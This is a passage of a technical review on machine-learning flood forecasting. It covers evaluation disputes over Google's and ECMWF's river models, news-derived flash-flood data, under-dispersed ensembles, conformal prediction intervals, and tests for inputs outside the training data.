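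Nearing and colleagues trained a second model to predict, from the descriptors, whether the LSTM would score above or below average at an unseen gauge. It was correct about 73% of the time, and they used a version of it to map the LSTM's expected skill in 1.03 million catchments. The map has the same weakness as the forecasts, because the second model also learned only from places with gauges.

### What counts as catching a flood

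Google deployed this model in more than 80 countries. In *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence didn't justify doing so. They rescored Google's published predictions under stricter rules.

The first objection is that Google computed the 10-year flow separately for the model and for the river, and counted a hit when each passed its own threshold. Suppose a model always predicts 80% of the true flow. If the river's 10-year flow is 500 cubic metres per second, the model's is 400. In a flood of 520 the model predicts 416, which is a hit by Google's rule but would be a miss if the prediction had to pass 500. The second objection is that Google allowed the two crossings to be up to two days apart.

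The table compares Google's rules with a test that uses the river's own threshold and requires a match on the same day. Li and colleagues pooled the floods from all gauges. All the predictions are for the current day, so forecasts made days ahead would do worse.

| Return period | Floods missed, Google's rules | Warnings false, Google's rules | Floods missed, stricter rules | Warnings false, stricter rules |
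|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50 years | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100 years | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

Google's threshold rule is reasonable for deciding when to warn people. A forecaster can issue a warning whenever the predicted flow exceeds the model's own 10-year flow, and an ungauged river has no other threshold to use. But mapping flood depths requires an accurate predicted flow, and the river's own threshold is a better test of that accuracy. Li and colleagues add that confidence in ungauged forecasts has to come from rivers with gauges, where predictions can be compared with real flows.

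Both timing rules are rather extreme. Under the same-day rule, a flood predicted one day late counts as both a miss and a false alarm. The two-day allowance is generous for small rivers, where a flood may be over within two days. Scores for a one-day allowance would be useful.

Even by Google's own rules, the model missed about four in five 50-year floods, and about four in five of its warnings at that level were false. That is a reason not to rely on it for rare floods, whichever side of this dispute is right. The 100-year figures are less certain because only about 260 of the 5,065 basins had a flood of that size on record.

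The LSTM still beat GloFAS under both sets of rules. Li and colleagues consider this comparison too weak, since regional systems calibrated to local rivers often do better than global ones. That gives countries with such a system a good reason to keep using it, but GloFAS remains the relevant comparison for countries without one.

### Almost three times as many gauges

According to Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*, the newer version is trained on data from nearly 16,000 gauges. Most of the added gauges come from Caravan, an open collection of river data. The model also uses forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model, and has a new architecture that handles missing weather data better.

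Cohen and colleagues report a median NSE of 0.83 for the current day at gauges in the training data. Withholding a gauge's records from training typically lowered its NSE by 0.12. The new version's forecasts six days ahead were as accurate as the old version's estimates for the current day at gauges in the training data, but at withheld gauges this held for only one day ahead.

Without GraphCast, the new version beat the old one at known gauges but not at withheld ones. Almost tripling the number of gauges and changing the architecture therefore brought no measurable gain on unseen rivers, where the improvement came from better weather forecasts. This may be because Caravan draws heavily on countries that already measure their rivers well, such as Denmark, Switzerland and Spain. The two versions also withheld gauges in different ways, which could hide a small gain. At withheld gauges, the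 improvement was smaller where lakes and reservoirs cover more of the catchment, as expected if the descriptors miss how dams operate.

In the public review of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026), the hydrologist Dai Yamazaki asks whether some "gauged" test rivers were in the new version's training data but not the old one's. If so, part of the six-day gain would come from training on those rivers' own records, which rivers without gauges don't have.

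The reviewers' other main concern is that the paper reports NSE and the components of KGE but no flood scores. GraphCast improves the timing of predicted flows but makes them less variable, because weather models trained to minimise squared error tend to smooth out extremes. Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz warn that this could lower the predicted flood peaks in the longer forecasts, where GraphCast otherwise helps most. Without flood scores, readers can't tell whether the new version correctly predicts more floods than the old one.

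### Reconstructed weather and forecast weather

Global river models are mostly trained on reconstructions of past weather, but the forecasts they receive in daily use have different errors. This is an input shift and can also be a response shift. If forecasts overstate the rain in a region, the model should predict less flow there from a forecast of 50 mm than from a reconstructed 50 mm.

*AIFL* measures the shift for one-day forecasts as the average change in wet-day rainfall needed to turn one distribution into the other, divided by the average wet-day rainfall. Forecasts that were 10% too wet on every wet day would give a value of 0.10. The median across 2,003 basins was 0.045, but a tenth of the basins exceeded 0.119 and the worst reached 0.638. The two kinds of weather data agreed best in North America and Europe, and differed most in parts of Africa and South America.

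ECMWF first trained the network on reconstructed weather for 18,588 basins from 1980 to 2019, then fine-tuned it on real forecasts from 2016 to 2019 for 2,010 of those basins. The fine-tuned network had a slightly modified median KGE of 0.66 in 2021–2024. Training on forecasts alone gave 0.645, and mixing the two kinds of data at random gave 0.604.

Most of the gain from fine-tuning came in basins where the model had performed worst. Average KGE rose from 0.21 to 0.44, but the score improved in only 45% of basins and fell by more than 0.1 in 23%. A forecaster responsible for one river should therefore test the model on that river both with and without fine-tuning.

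The score of 0.66 applies to one-day weather forecasts and to rivers that were in the training data, so it doesn't measure how well the model would do on ungauged rivers. With ten-day forecasts the median KGE drops to 0.215, and beyond five days the median NSE is negative.

Google's newer model also mixes reconstructed and forecast weather, using reconstructions for the years before the forecast archives begin. This assumes that the two are similar enough. Konold and Schulz point out that the paper doesn't test this assumption, and the differences ECMWF measured are a good reason to test it.

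ECMWF's article on *AIFL* says that the model gave no false alarms for return periods up to 50 years. The detailed scores, which require a match on the same day, are less flattering:

| Return period | Floods caught, model's own threshold | Warnings false, model's own threshold | Floods caught, river's threshold | Warnings false, river's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 39% | 15% | 50% | 58% |
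| 5 years | 14% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| 10 years | 0% | 0% | 25% | 71% |
| 20 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| 50 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With the model's own thresholds, false alarms disappear only at the 10-year level and above, where the model also detects no floods. A model that never issued a warning would score the same at those levels. (According to the paper's conclusion, the model catches a third of 50-year floods, but the paper's table gives zero.) The team attributes the missed floods to the squared-error loss, which discourages high predictions. The LSTM's ceiling on predicted flow may also contribute.

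Storm Henk, which flooded parts of Belgium in January 2024, shows how a low threshold can make a flood look rarer than it was. The model successfully signalled a flood at the Straimont gauge six days ahead. ECMWF's article describes it as roughly a 20-year flood, but it was about a 5-year flood according to the river's own record. The two figures differ because the model's 20-year threshold at this gauge is about 30% too low.

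### Flash floods learned from the news

Zlydenko and colleagues built the flood records for Google's urban flash-flood model from news articles in 80 languages whose main subject was flooding. They translated the articles into English, then used Gemini to separate reports of actual floods from warnings and policy stories, work out dates from phrases such as "last Tuesday", and identify the neighbourhoods and streets. Mapping software converted these places into geographic areas.

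The team checked a sample by hand and found that 60% of the records had the right place and time, and 82% were close enough to be useful, for example within a day of the reported peak. If the sample is representative, roughly 470,000 of the 2.6 million records are not accurate enough to use. The collection includes between 85% and 100% of the severe floods that GDACS, a disaster-alert service of the United Nations and the European Commission, listed between 2020 and 2026.

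Unreported floods are the larger problem. Let p be the true chance of a flood on a day with certain weather, and r the share of floods that reach the news. The training data then include floods on a fraction r × p of such days. Suppose p is 10% in two cities, but the press covers 90% of floods in one and 30% in the other. A network that fits these records perfectly will predict a 9% chance in the first city and 3% in the second. Its descriptors include urban density and other signs of human activity, which tend to go with more news coverage, so the network can learn to predict fewer floods where there are fewer reporters.

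Missing reports distort the test scores as well. If the press covers 30% of floods regardless of whether the model predicted them, a model whose warnings are all correct will have a measured precision of 30%. Zlydenko and Cohen checked 100 alerts per continent by hand and found that many apparent false alarms were real floods. The number of records also grows steeply towards 2020–2025 along with the amount of digitised news, so a rise in recorded floods is weak evidence of a changing climate.

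To avoid some of these problems, Zlydenko and Cohen measured recall on the GDACS list instead. They report that their model's precision and recall in much of South America and South-East Asia match those in the richest countries. They also describe its results in many of the most flood-prone countries as similar to those of US flash-flood warnings (22% recall and 44% precision). This is encouraging for places with no warnings at all, but a system with 22% recall misses nearly four in five of the listed floods. The comparison also counts an alert for a whole square as much as a warning for the right valley. Each square covers 400 square kilometres and, at Google's minimum population density, at least 40,000 people, so an alert can't replace a street-scale depth map.

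Google omitted countries with fewer than ten reference floods from its score maps. The omission is statistically sound, because a recall of 22% measured on ten floods has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. But it leaves many of the countries with the least data without a published score, including many in Africa, where news records may be the only evidence of past floods. Google could pool these countries. Thirty countries with five floods each would provide 150 floods, which would cut the standard error to about 3 points if the floods are independent. The pooled score would be an average, so it could still hide a country where the model fails.

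## What error bars are worth outside the training range

People who live by an ungauged river, or in a country without published scores, can't check a flood model's past errors, so they depend on each prediction's error bars. For large floods, these are often several times too narrow. Methods for correcting them need known errors from similar floods, and there are none outside the training range.

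### Noisy data and limited training

Part of the uncertainty in a flood prediction, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise. Rain gauges miss the centre of a cloudburst, river gauges misread a flood, and storms with the same recorded rain can cause different floods. Better instruments would reduce this uncertainty, but more storms measured in the same way would not. Another part, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from limited training data. It shrinks as developers add data, and it should be largest where they have none.

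In the earlier example of five days with nearly identical recorded weather, the river reached 40 mm/day on four days and 180 mm/day on one, and the network predicted the mean, 68 mm/day. With thousands more such days, the network could estimate the mean more precisely, but it still couldn't predict which days would reach 180 mm/day.

Developers often use ensemble spread to estimate epistemic uncertainty, taking 1.96 times the spread on either side of the average prediction as a 95% interval. But the spread leaves out the noise. In the example, every model in the ensemble would learn to predict about 68 mm/day, so the spread would be close to zero even though the river never comes within 28 mm/day of that prediction.

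Some ensembles vary the inputs instead of the network. Garofalo and colleagues ran their Forlì surrogate 50 times with altered inputs, and 8.0% of locations had a flood probability between 5% and 95%. The map looks almost certain for the other 92%, but its probabilities don't account for the surrogate's own errors.

A network can also output a whole distribution. For a normal curve it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimises

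loss = ln σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is the observed flow. A small σ lowers the first term but makes every error more costly in the second, so the best σ is the typical size of the error. In the example this gives μ = 68 and σ = 56, which does include the noise. But the 95% interval then runs from −42 to 178 mm/day. It contains impossible negative flows and still misses the flood of 180.

Predicted distributions of river flow need to be asymmetric. *Uncertainty estimation with deep learning for rainfall–runoff modeling* (Klotz, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) sets up a benchmark for networks that output distributions. One of its models, CMAL, is an LSTM that combines several asymmetric distributions. Other networks predict quantiles directly, such as the flow that the river should exceed 5% of the time. *QDeepGR4J* (2025) does this with an ensemble of hybrid models for Australian catchments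 and gets better interval scores than ordinary deep-learning models.

A model's predicted uncertainty, σ, can be accurate in conditions like those it was trained on. *Overcoming "Physics Shock" in Earth Observation* (2026) reports that a flood-depth network's predicted variance rose almost one for one with its actual squared error. Outside the training range, however, the model extrapolates σ just as it does the prediction μ, with no training data there to correct either. An LSTM also computes σ from the same bounded hidden values as the flow, so σ has a ceiling too.

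### Ten copies of a river model in western Canada

Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, measured how ensemble spread compares with actual error as flows become more extreme. They trained ten copies of an LSTM on 269 catchments without regulated rivers in British Columbia and Alberta, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They trained on data from 1980–2005, used 2006–2012 to decide when to stop training, and tested on 2013–2022. The median NSE in the test years was 0.75, which is typical for a regional model of this kind.

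For any group of days, they calculated

ratio = SD(observed flow − ensemble mean) / (s × √((M + 1) / M))

Here s is the ensemble spread, M is the number of copies, and SD is the standard deviation of the errors within the group. The standard deviation leaves out the average error, so a constant bias doesn't raise the ratio. The square root, about 1.05 for ten copies, accounts for the uncertainty in the ensemble mean. If the river behaved like an eleventh copy of the model, the ratio would be 1. An ensemble with a ratio above 1 is under-dispersed, meaning its copies differ less from each other than from the river.

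The ratio was about 2.1 for ordinary flows and rose steeply in floods. The thresholds below the first row come from each catchment's own record for 1980–2005:

| Observed flow | Days, all catchments | Ratio | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 90% of test flows | 789,799 | 2.1 | 65% |
| Above the 90th percentile | 100,974 | 5.65 | 27% |
| Above the 99th percentile | 13,295 | 10.40 | 15% |
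| Above the 99.9th percentile | 2,023 | 14.41 | 11% |
| Above the historical maximum | 603 | 17.93 | 9% |

The percentages in the last column are a rough guide, because they assume normal errors with no bias and real errors don't meet either condition. At a ratio of 5.65, an interval of 1.96 spreads on either side of the prediction extends only 1.96 / 5.65 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations of the actual error each way, and 27% of a normal distribution lies that close to its centre. In the top tenth of observed flows, the river ran 1.3 mm/day higher than predicted on average, and this bias lowers the coverage. But a few very large errors can inflate the standard deviation, in which case the interval covers more of the remaining days than the table suggests.

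In 2013–2022, the model faced days above the 99.9th percentile 2.3 times as often as expected from its training period. One decade is too short to show how much of this increase is due to warming. Record floods also tend to occur in many places at once, so error bars that fail on record floods would fail across a whole region in the same storm. *Forecast-Horizon Based Probabilistic Approach for Communicating Uncertainty in Operational Flood Inundation Mapping* (Battula, 2026) reports that Tropical Cyclone Helene pushed at least 63 river gauges past their recorded peaks in September 2024.

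### Why the copies agree when they are all wrong

Gallant and Wilson split the error of copy m into two parts:

error of copy m = b + δₘ

Every copy has the same b, while δₘ depends on the copy's random start. Subtracting one copy's prediction from another's cancels b, so the spread does not reflect b at all. Suppose the river reaches 50 mm/day and three copies predict 29, 30 and 31. Their spread is 1 mm/day, but they are all about 20 mm/day too low.

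Much of a learned model's error on a record flood belongs in b, because all ten copies have the same design, training floods and rainfall data. If the rainfall data are too low for a storm, every copy underestimates the flood. An LSTM's ceiling probably adds to b too. Copies trained on the same floods should have similar ceilings, so a storm that pushes them all close to the limit will produce similar outputs.

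Adding copies gives a more precise estimate of the spread but no information about b. *Fast and uncertainty-aware super-resolution of compound flooding using latent diffusion models* (Herath Mudiyanselage, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates many possible flood maps from the same inputs. It likewise reports diminishing returns from larger ensembles alone.

### Ranking errors and sizing them

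The spread is still useful for ranking predictions by likely error. When Gallant and Wilson removed the 10% of days with the largest spread, the RMSE of the remaining days fell to 29% of its original value. Removing the 10% with the largest actual errors, the best possible choice, would have cut it to 14% of the original. Removing days at random would have left it unchanged.

Spread can rank errors correctly even when it is far too small, because ranking depends only on order. If three predictions have spreads of 1, 2 and 3 mm/day and errors of 2, 10 and 50 mm/day, the spread ranks them perfectly, yet the largest error is about 17 times its spread. Catchments where the spread ranked errors well did not have spreads closer to the size of the errors. The median ratio of error to spread was 3.45 in the best-ranked tenth of catchments, compared with 2.48 in the worst-ranked tenth.

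Much of the spread's skill at ranking days by error comes from the size of the flow, because both spread and error grow with flow. Removing the 10% of days with the highest predicted flow cut the RMSE to 35% of its original value, almost as large a reduction as removing the 10% with the largest spread. The spread ranked errors less well within the top 10% of observed flows, where a warning matters most. Removing the 10% of these days with the largest spread left 61% of the RMSE, whereas a perfect ranking would have left 21%.

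No single multiplier can correct every spread, because error grows faster than spread. Across the lower nine tenths of predicted flow, the error was proportional to the spread raised to the power 1.30 (95% range 1.20 to 1.41), so when the spread grows tenfold, the error grows about twentyfold. Multiplying all spreads by 2.1 would correct those for the ordinary days in the table, but would raise coverage for flows above the record only from 9% to about 18%. Multiplying by 17.93 would correct the spreads for flows above the record, but would make the intervals for ordinary days more than eight times too wide.

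Gallant and Wilson therefore recommend either a flow-dependent correction or networks that output a distribution. The correction is the better option where past errors exist, but it cannot be calculated for a predicted flow higher than any in the past, because there are no past errors at that flow.

### How much of the ratio is the model's fault

Grouping days by observed flow inflates the ratio, because the top group then includes days when the model predicted little flow and the river flooded anyway. Those days have large errors but small spreads, since spread grows with predicted flow. Grouping by predicted flow avoids this. The ratio then rises from 2.1 in the lowest tenth to 4.4 in the ninth and 4.3 in the highest. The average bias in the highest tenth is 0.25 mm/day, compared with 1.3 mm/day when days are grouped by observed flow.

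At a ratio of 4.3, a 95% interval covers only about 35% of outcomes under the same normal assumption. The 4.3 ratio is more relevant to a forecaster, who knows only the predicted flow. The 17.93 ratio comes from days that turned out to break records, so it doesn't mean that a forecaster should expect errors 18 times the spread whenever the model predicts a large flood.

River gauges are also least reliable in large floods. Most gauges measure the water level and convert it to flow with a curve fitted to past measurements, and in a record flood that curve is an extrapolation. Errors are typically 10 to 20% at high flows and can be larger in extreme floods. But if gauge errors accounted for half of the error variance on record days, the ratio would fall only by a factor of √2, from 17.93 to about 12.7.

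All 269 catchments had a ratio above 1, although the best had a ratio of only 1.03. Even an ideal ensemble would have a ratio above 1, because its spread isn't meant to include noise, so the growth of the ratio is more informative than its size. The study covers one region and one fairly simple LSTM, with rain and temperature as its only weather inputs.

### Conformal prediction with nine floods

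Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the errors and works with any model. In the split version, developers keep some past floods out of training, record the model's errors on them and use those errors to set the width of future intervals. For an interval with a coverage of 1 − α, the half-width is the k-th smallest of the n recorded errors, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

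Suppose a depth model made errors of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11, 15 and 24 centimetres on nine such floods. For 90% coverage, k = 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the half-width is the ninth error, 24 centimetres, and a prediction of 60 centimetres becomes an interval from 36 to 84. If the next flood's error is ranked by size with these nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places, so it has a one-in-ten chance of being the largest and falling outside the interval. For 95% coverage, k would be 10, but there is no tenth error, so the interval is infinitely wide. A finite interval requires at least 19 floods for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%.

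The argument requires the old and new floods to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint probability. River flows usually violate this condition, as Auer, Gauch and colleagues explain in *A data-centric perspective on the information needed for hydrological uncertainty predictions* (2024). Errors on neighbouring days are similar, errors are larger in floods than at low flow, and climate change and new infrastructure alter the errors over time.

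Even when the condition holds, the coverage is only an average. If 1% of days have floods, a method can cover 91% of ordinary days and no flood days, and still reach 90% overall.

Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids*, provide a real example from Himachal Pradesh in northern India. They mapped how prone each place is to flash floods, using flood locations from radar images, and calibrated on data from 2018–2022. The conformal method attached to each location a set containing "flood", "no flood" or both, which should include the right answer 90% of the time. In the 2023 monsoon, which killed 404 people in the state, the sets were right 82.9% of the time:

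| Predicted susceptibility | Coverage in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Low | 96.3% |
| Moderate | 60.9% |
| High | 45.3% |
| Very high | 59.3% |

The study attributes the failures in high-risk places to errors in the radar-based flood records. That can't be the whole explanation, because calibration errors already include any mistakes in the records if those mistakes stay the same from year to year. A change between the earlier seasons and 2023 probably contributed to the overall shortfall. The study recommends immediate investment where susceptibility is very high and the uncertainty range is narrow, but its uncertainty estimates are least reliable in the high-risk classes.

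Developers can calibrate error bars separately for each class of places, so that low-risk areas don't hide failures elsewhere. Each class then needs its own record of past floods, and the rarest class has the fewest floods to calibrate on.

### Giving more weight to relevant errors

When the inputs shift, developers can weight each calibration error by the density ratio w, which importance weighting also uses. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), Tibshirani and others proved in 2019 that this weighting restores the stated coverage when the ratio is known exactly.

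Each recorded error receives a share of the total weight, and so does the new flood, whose error counts as infinite because nobody knows its true size. The shares are added from the smallest error upwards, and the half-width is the error at which their sum reaches the required coverage. If the three largest of the nine errors above came from severe storms, which have become five times as common, and the next storm is severe too, each of these four storms has a weight of 5. The six ordinary storms each keep a weight of about 1, so the total is 6 + 3 × 5 + 5 = 26. The sum of the shares reaches 62% at an error of 15 centimetres and 81% at 24, so an 80% interval needs a half-width of 24 centimetres, compared with 15 without weights. A 90% interval would be infinitely wide, because the shares of all nine recorded errors add up to only 81%.

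An infinite interval is useless for planning, but it does contain the true value. Beyond the training range, the method can also fail in a way that is harder to notice. The training density is zero there, so the density ratio is undefined, but developers have to estimate the ratio from data, and their estimate can still be finite. The resulting interval looks normal but has no coverage guarantee. As with importance weighting, the weights can't correct a response shift.

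*Distribution-free flash-flood human-impact forecasting under temporal covariate shift* used weighted conformal prediction to predict which of 6,137 flood events in Texas from 2005 to 2019 would harm people, with the last two years held out. The weights, which correct for a moderate shift in rainfall and other inputs, cut the share of harmless events that the system flagged from 48.4% to 13.8%, at similar recall. But fewer than 2% of the events were harmful, so recall for the worst-performing group of places could only be shown to be at least 21%. Certifying 80 to 90% would take roughly 50 to 100 more harmful events, by the paper's estimate.

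### Learning from recent misses

Adaptive conformal methods don't need exchangeability or a density ratio. They adjust the interval after each observation. In a simple version, the half-width q changes by

q ← q + η × (miss − α)

where miss is 1 if the last observation fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and η sets the step size. With η = 5 centimetres and α = 0.10, each miss widens the interval by 4.5 centimetres on either side and each hit narrows it by 0.5. One miss balances nine hits, so over a long period about 90% of observations fall inside, even if the climate changes.

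After 30 ordinary days without a miss, the interval's half-width has shrunk by 15 centimetres, so the interval is at its narrowest when the flood arrives. The miss then adds 4.5 centimetres to the half-width, whether the prediction was off by 30 centimetres or by 3 metres. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference* (2025) makes the adjustment depend on the size of the miss, but the adjustment still comes after the flood.

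Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler (2026), in *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams*, compared four methods that update prediction intervals as data arrive. One of them, which tracks a quantile, could lose coverage after abrupt changes. A flood is such a change, though the study's data weren't about floods. Updating the prediction model as well as the interval gave a much better balance of coverage and width.

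Updating error bars with new observations works well for slower changes. Auer and colleagues tested HopCPT on 531 US catchments over nine years. The method weights past errors by how similar the conditions were to the current ones, and it can add new errors to its memory as they arrive. Without updates, its 90% intervals covered 87.1% of flows. Daily updates raised this to 90.2%, and yearly updates recovered about half of the lost coverage. On one river, the flow had shifted within a few years although nothing in the inputs showed why, and only the updated version adjusted. Adaptive methods are therefore one of the few defences against response shift, but they only work where the river has a gauge.

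Auer and colleagues also tested rivers without gauges, where there is no feedback. CMAL's 90% intervals covered only about 75% of flows on rivers outside its training data. A version of HopCPT that learned to rely on errors from other rivers covered 88%, with intervals about a fifth wider. CMAL still had the better combined score for width and misses, which suggests its misses were small.

On gauged rivers, using errors from other catchments made little difference on average but improved coverage at peak flows, because no single river has had enough floods. Gharsallaoui (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Streamflow Forecasting via Spatio-Temportal Conformal Prediction*, likewise found that using the links between rivers made intervals much narrower and kept their coverage reliable. Pooling rivers is the most promising of these approaches for rare floods because it extends the range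 of known errors up to the largest flood on any of the rivers. It raises an LSTM's ceiling for the same reason.

A planner who runs a model for 2080 can't use feedback at all, because the observations won't exist for decades.

### Flood maps of places the model has never seen

Two studies from 2026 tested conformal methods on maps of floods that have already happened. Neural networks draw these maps from satellite radar, which works through cloud. This is easier than predicting a flood because the radar image shows the water itself.

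Nisfer, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Sentinel-1 Flood Maps under Event Shift*, tried to limit the share of water that a map misses to 10% on average. Their network gives each pixel a probability of being flooded, and the map marks every pixel above a threshold t. Lowering t reduces the missed water but enlarges the mapped flood. With n labelled images for calibration, the method picks the highest t that satisfies

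(n × average share missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.10

One study trained and calibrated a network on all flood events except one, then applied it to the remaining event, repeating this for ten events around the world. The map missed 17% of the water in Somalia and 20% in Nigeria, although Nigeria had only four images. For the other eight events, the method set the threshold to zero, which marks every pixel as flooded, so the maps miss no water but are worthless. In the United States, the false flooding covered more than 20 times the area of the real water.

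The zero thresholds came from the calibration events, before the method had used any data from the new location, so the change of location can't be the only cause. The network must have given some flooded pixels probabilities near zero even in the calibration events. Moving the threshold, as conformal methods do, can't correct the network's ranking of pixels.

Nisfer and colleagues then recalibrated the threshold with labelled images from the new event itself, repeating each test with 30 random selections of images. They counted a success when the threshold was above zero and the map missed no more than 10%:

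| Local labelled images | Events in the main test | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 2 of 210 |
| 20 | 5 | 12 of 150 |
| 50 | 3 | 24 of 90 |

Every success in the table came from Paraguay. Part of the difficulty is that small calibration sets leave little room for error. The formula allows an average miss of only 1% on ten calibration images, compared with 5.5% on 20 and 8.2% on 50. Even with 50 images, the typical map of Paraguay had a CSI of only 0.27. These results come from one network design, and a different one might do better. The labels also count permanent lakes and rivers as flooded. The results still show why a promise about missed water means little unless the developers also report how much dry land the map marks as flooded.

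*Quantifying and Communicating Uncertainty in SAR-Based Flood Mapping via Density-Aware Neural Networks* (Li, Matgen and Chini, 2026) describes a network that identifies unfamiliar inputs by how far they lie from the training data and can leave them unmapped. The paper scores each detector by the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar input as more uncertain than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. The distance-based detector scored 0.921 and an ensemble scored 0.603, which fits the finding that the copies of a network in an ensemble often agree even on inputs unlike their training data. The network missed 36.9% of the water when it mapped every input, and still missed 28.5% of the water in the inputs it did not flag as unfamiliar.

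## How to recognise and test for conditions outside the training data

Any flood model can include a check that compares new inputs with the training data, like the radar network that leaves unfamiliar images unmapped. The check needs no observed flood, so a planner can run it for an ungauged river or for the year 2080. But it can only detect input shift, and it doesn't show how large the error will be. To measure the error, developers have to withhold whole storms, places or periods from training and test the model on them, but many published scores come from easier tests.

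### Measuring how unfamiliar a storm is

The simplest check is whether each input lies between its lowest and highest training values, but this misses gaps in the data and new combinations of inputs. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space*, proposed a check for environmental maps that uses distance instead. They first put all inputs on a common scale:

scaled input = weight × (value − training mean) / training standard deviation

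The weight is the input's importance to the model, for example how much the squared error grows when someone shuffles that input's values. The dissimilarity index is then

index = distance to the nearest training case / average distance between training cases

Suppose a flood model has three inputs, and a planner wants to use it for a storm in a new city (all numbers here are invented):

| Input | Standard deviation | Weight | New storm and city | Nearest training case | Scaled difference |
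|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak hourly rain | 10 mm | 2 | 55 mm | 45 mm | 2.0 |
| Average slope | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2% | −0.5 |
| Sealed ground | 15% | 0.5 | 80% | 65% | 0.5 |

The distance is √(2.0² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.12. If training cases are on average 2.8 apart, the index is 2.12 / 2.8 ≈ 0.76.

The threshold comes from cross-validation, which divides the training data into groups called folds and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others. Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index for every training case, looking for neighbours only in other folds. The threshold is the largest of these values after excluding outliers, which are values that exceed the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.14 and 0.30, the threshold can be at most 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.54. The new storm is therefore outside what Meyer and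 Pebesma call the area of applicability, where the cross-validation error should hold on average.

Rain contributes most of the distance. A storm of 47 mm in the same city would have an index of 0.29 or less, so the model would be applicable to it but not to the heavier storm.

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks across Europe, where they knew the true values. On average, the error matched the cross-validation error inside the area of applicability and was much larger outside it. In one example task, the RMSE was 0.07 inside and 0.44 outside, for a variable between 0 and 1. The index also followed the pattern of the true errors, but ensemble spread didn't. The tasks were favourable because the simulated variable depended only on climate data that the model received. Even so, the error estimated from the index explained on average only 21% of the variation in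 true error within the area. The index is therefore more useful for deciding whether to trust a prediction than for estimating the size of its error.

For flood models, the area of applicability depends heavily on the choice of folds. One simulated flood supplies thousands of map cells, and with random folds nearly every cell has an almost identical neighbour in another fold. The threshold is then tiny, and almost any new storm exceeds it. Using whole storms or cities as folds makes the area of applicability larger, but developers then have to report a larger error for it.

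### What a distance check can't detect

The index reflects only the model's inputs. In the earlier example of two cities that differ only in their drains, a model trained on the first city would get an index of zero for the second if drainage wasn't one of its inputs, even though the flood there is much shallower. Similarly, a higher sea level doesn't change the index for the first version of CASPIAN, because sea level isn't one of its inputs.

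It also depends on a single neighbour, so one isolated training storm has the same effect as a hundred similar ones. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues therefore count how many training cases lie within the threshold (*Estimation of local training data point densities*, 2025). In their simulations, predictions were generally more accurate where this count was higher.

Distances become less informative as the number of inputs grows. Google's river model has 92 catchment descriptors. If 92 inputs were independent, normally distributed and equally weighted, the distances between pairs of cases would vary by only about 7% around their average, compared with about 42% for three inputs. Raising one input to three standard deviations above its mean would increase the typical distance to a training case by only about 2%, so a distance test could miss a record storm. Giving rain a large weight helps,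 although Meyer and Pebesma (2020) acknowledged in a preprint that their weighting lacks a formal statistical argument. A river model's 365 days of weather also need to be condensed into a few quantities, such as peak rain and the past month's total.

A related difficulty affects the common definition of extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training data. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains every training point, like a rubber band around pins on a board. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new cases almost never fall inside it. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball: as the number of dimensions d grows, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of training points exceeds

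2^(d/2) / d

For 92 dimensions, the requirement is more than 700 billion points. Correlated descriptors lower it, but probably not to the roughly 16,000 gauges Google has. Balestriero and colleagues ran a test on photographs, using subsets of the 512 features that a trained network computes for each image. With 10 features, 90% of test images were inside the hull of a million training images, compared with only 1% with 30 features.

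Image networks still classify such photographs well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of accuracy. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replies that the features can be compressed to eight dimensions or fewer with almost no loss of accuracy, and that most test images then lie inside the hull. But he agrees that the hull is the wrong criterion, and finds that closeness to training images predicts accuracy better.

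Checking whether inputs fall outside the convex hull of the training data would flag nearly every new catchment, so it is useless as a warning for flood models. Leaving the hull may still be harmful. Image networks perform well outside it, but their test images came from the same collections as their training images, whereas a record storm differs from the training data in the input that matters most. Developers can examine how a model responds to such storms by running it on synthetic design storms, as in the Swiss experiment.

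### How the choice of test data hides a shift

A test score indicates how well a model will perform in new conditions only if the test cases differ from the training data as much as those conditions will. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from mapping plant species in South America. The model's R² was 0.71 in cross-validation with random folds, but the same kind of model scored 0.47 when the test points were about as far from the training points as the places on the map were.

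Random splits of flood data put samples from the same storms and streets in both the training and test sets. Withholding the last years of the record tests the model on new storms, but in places already in the training data, and those years may have been mild. A whole-event split withholds every sample from a storm, but the model may have trained on the same streets in another storm. A whole-region split withholds every sample from a region, but may leave neighbouring regions' records of the same storm in the training set.

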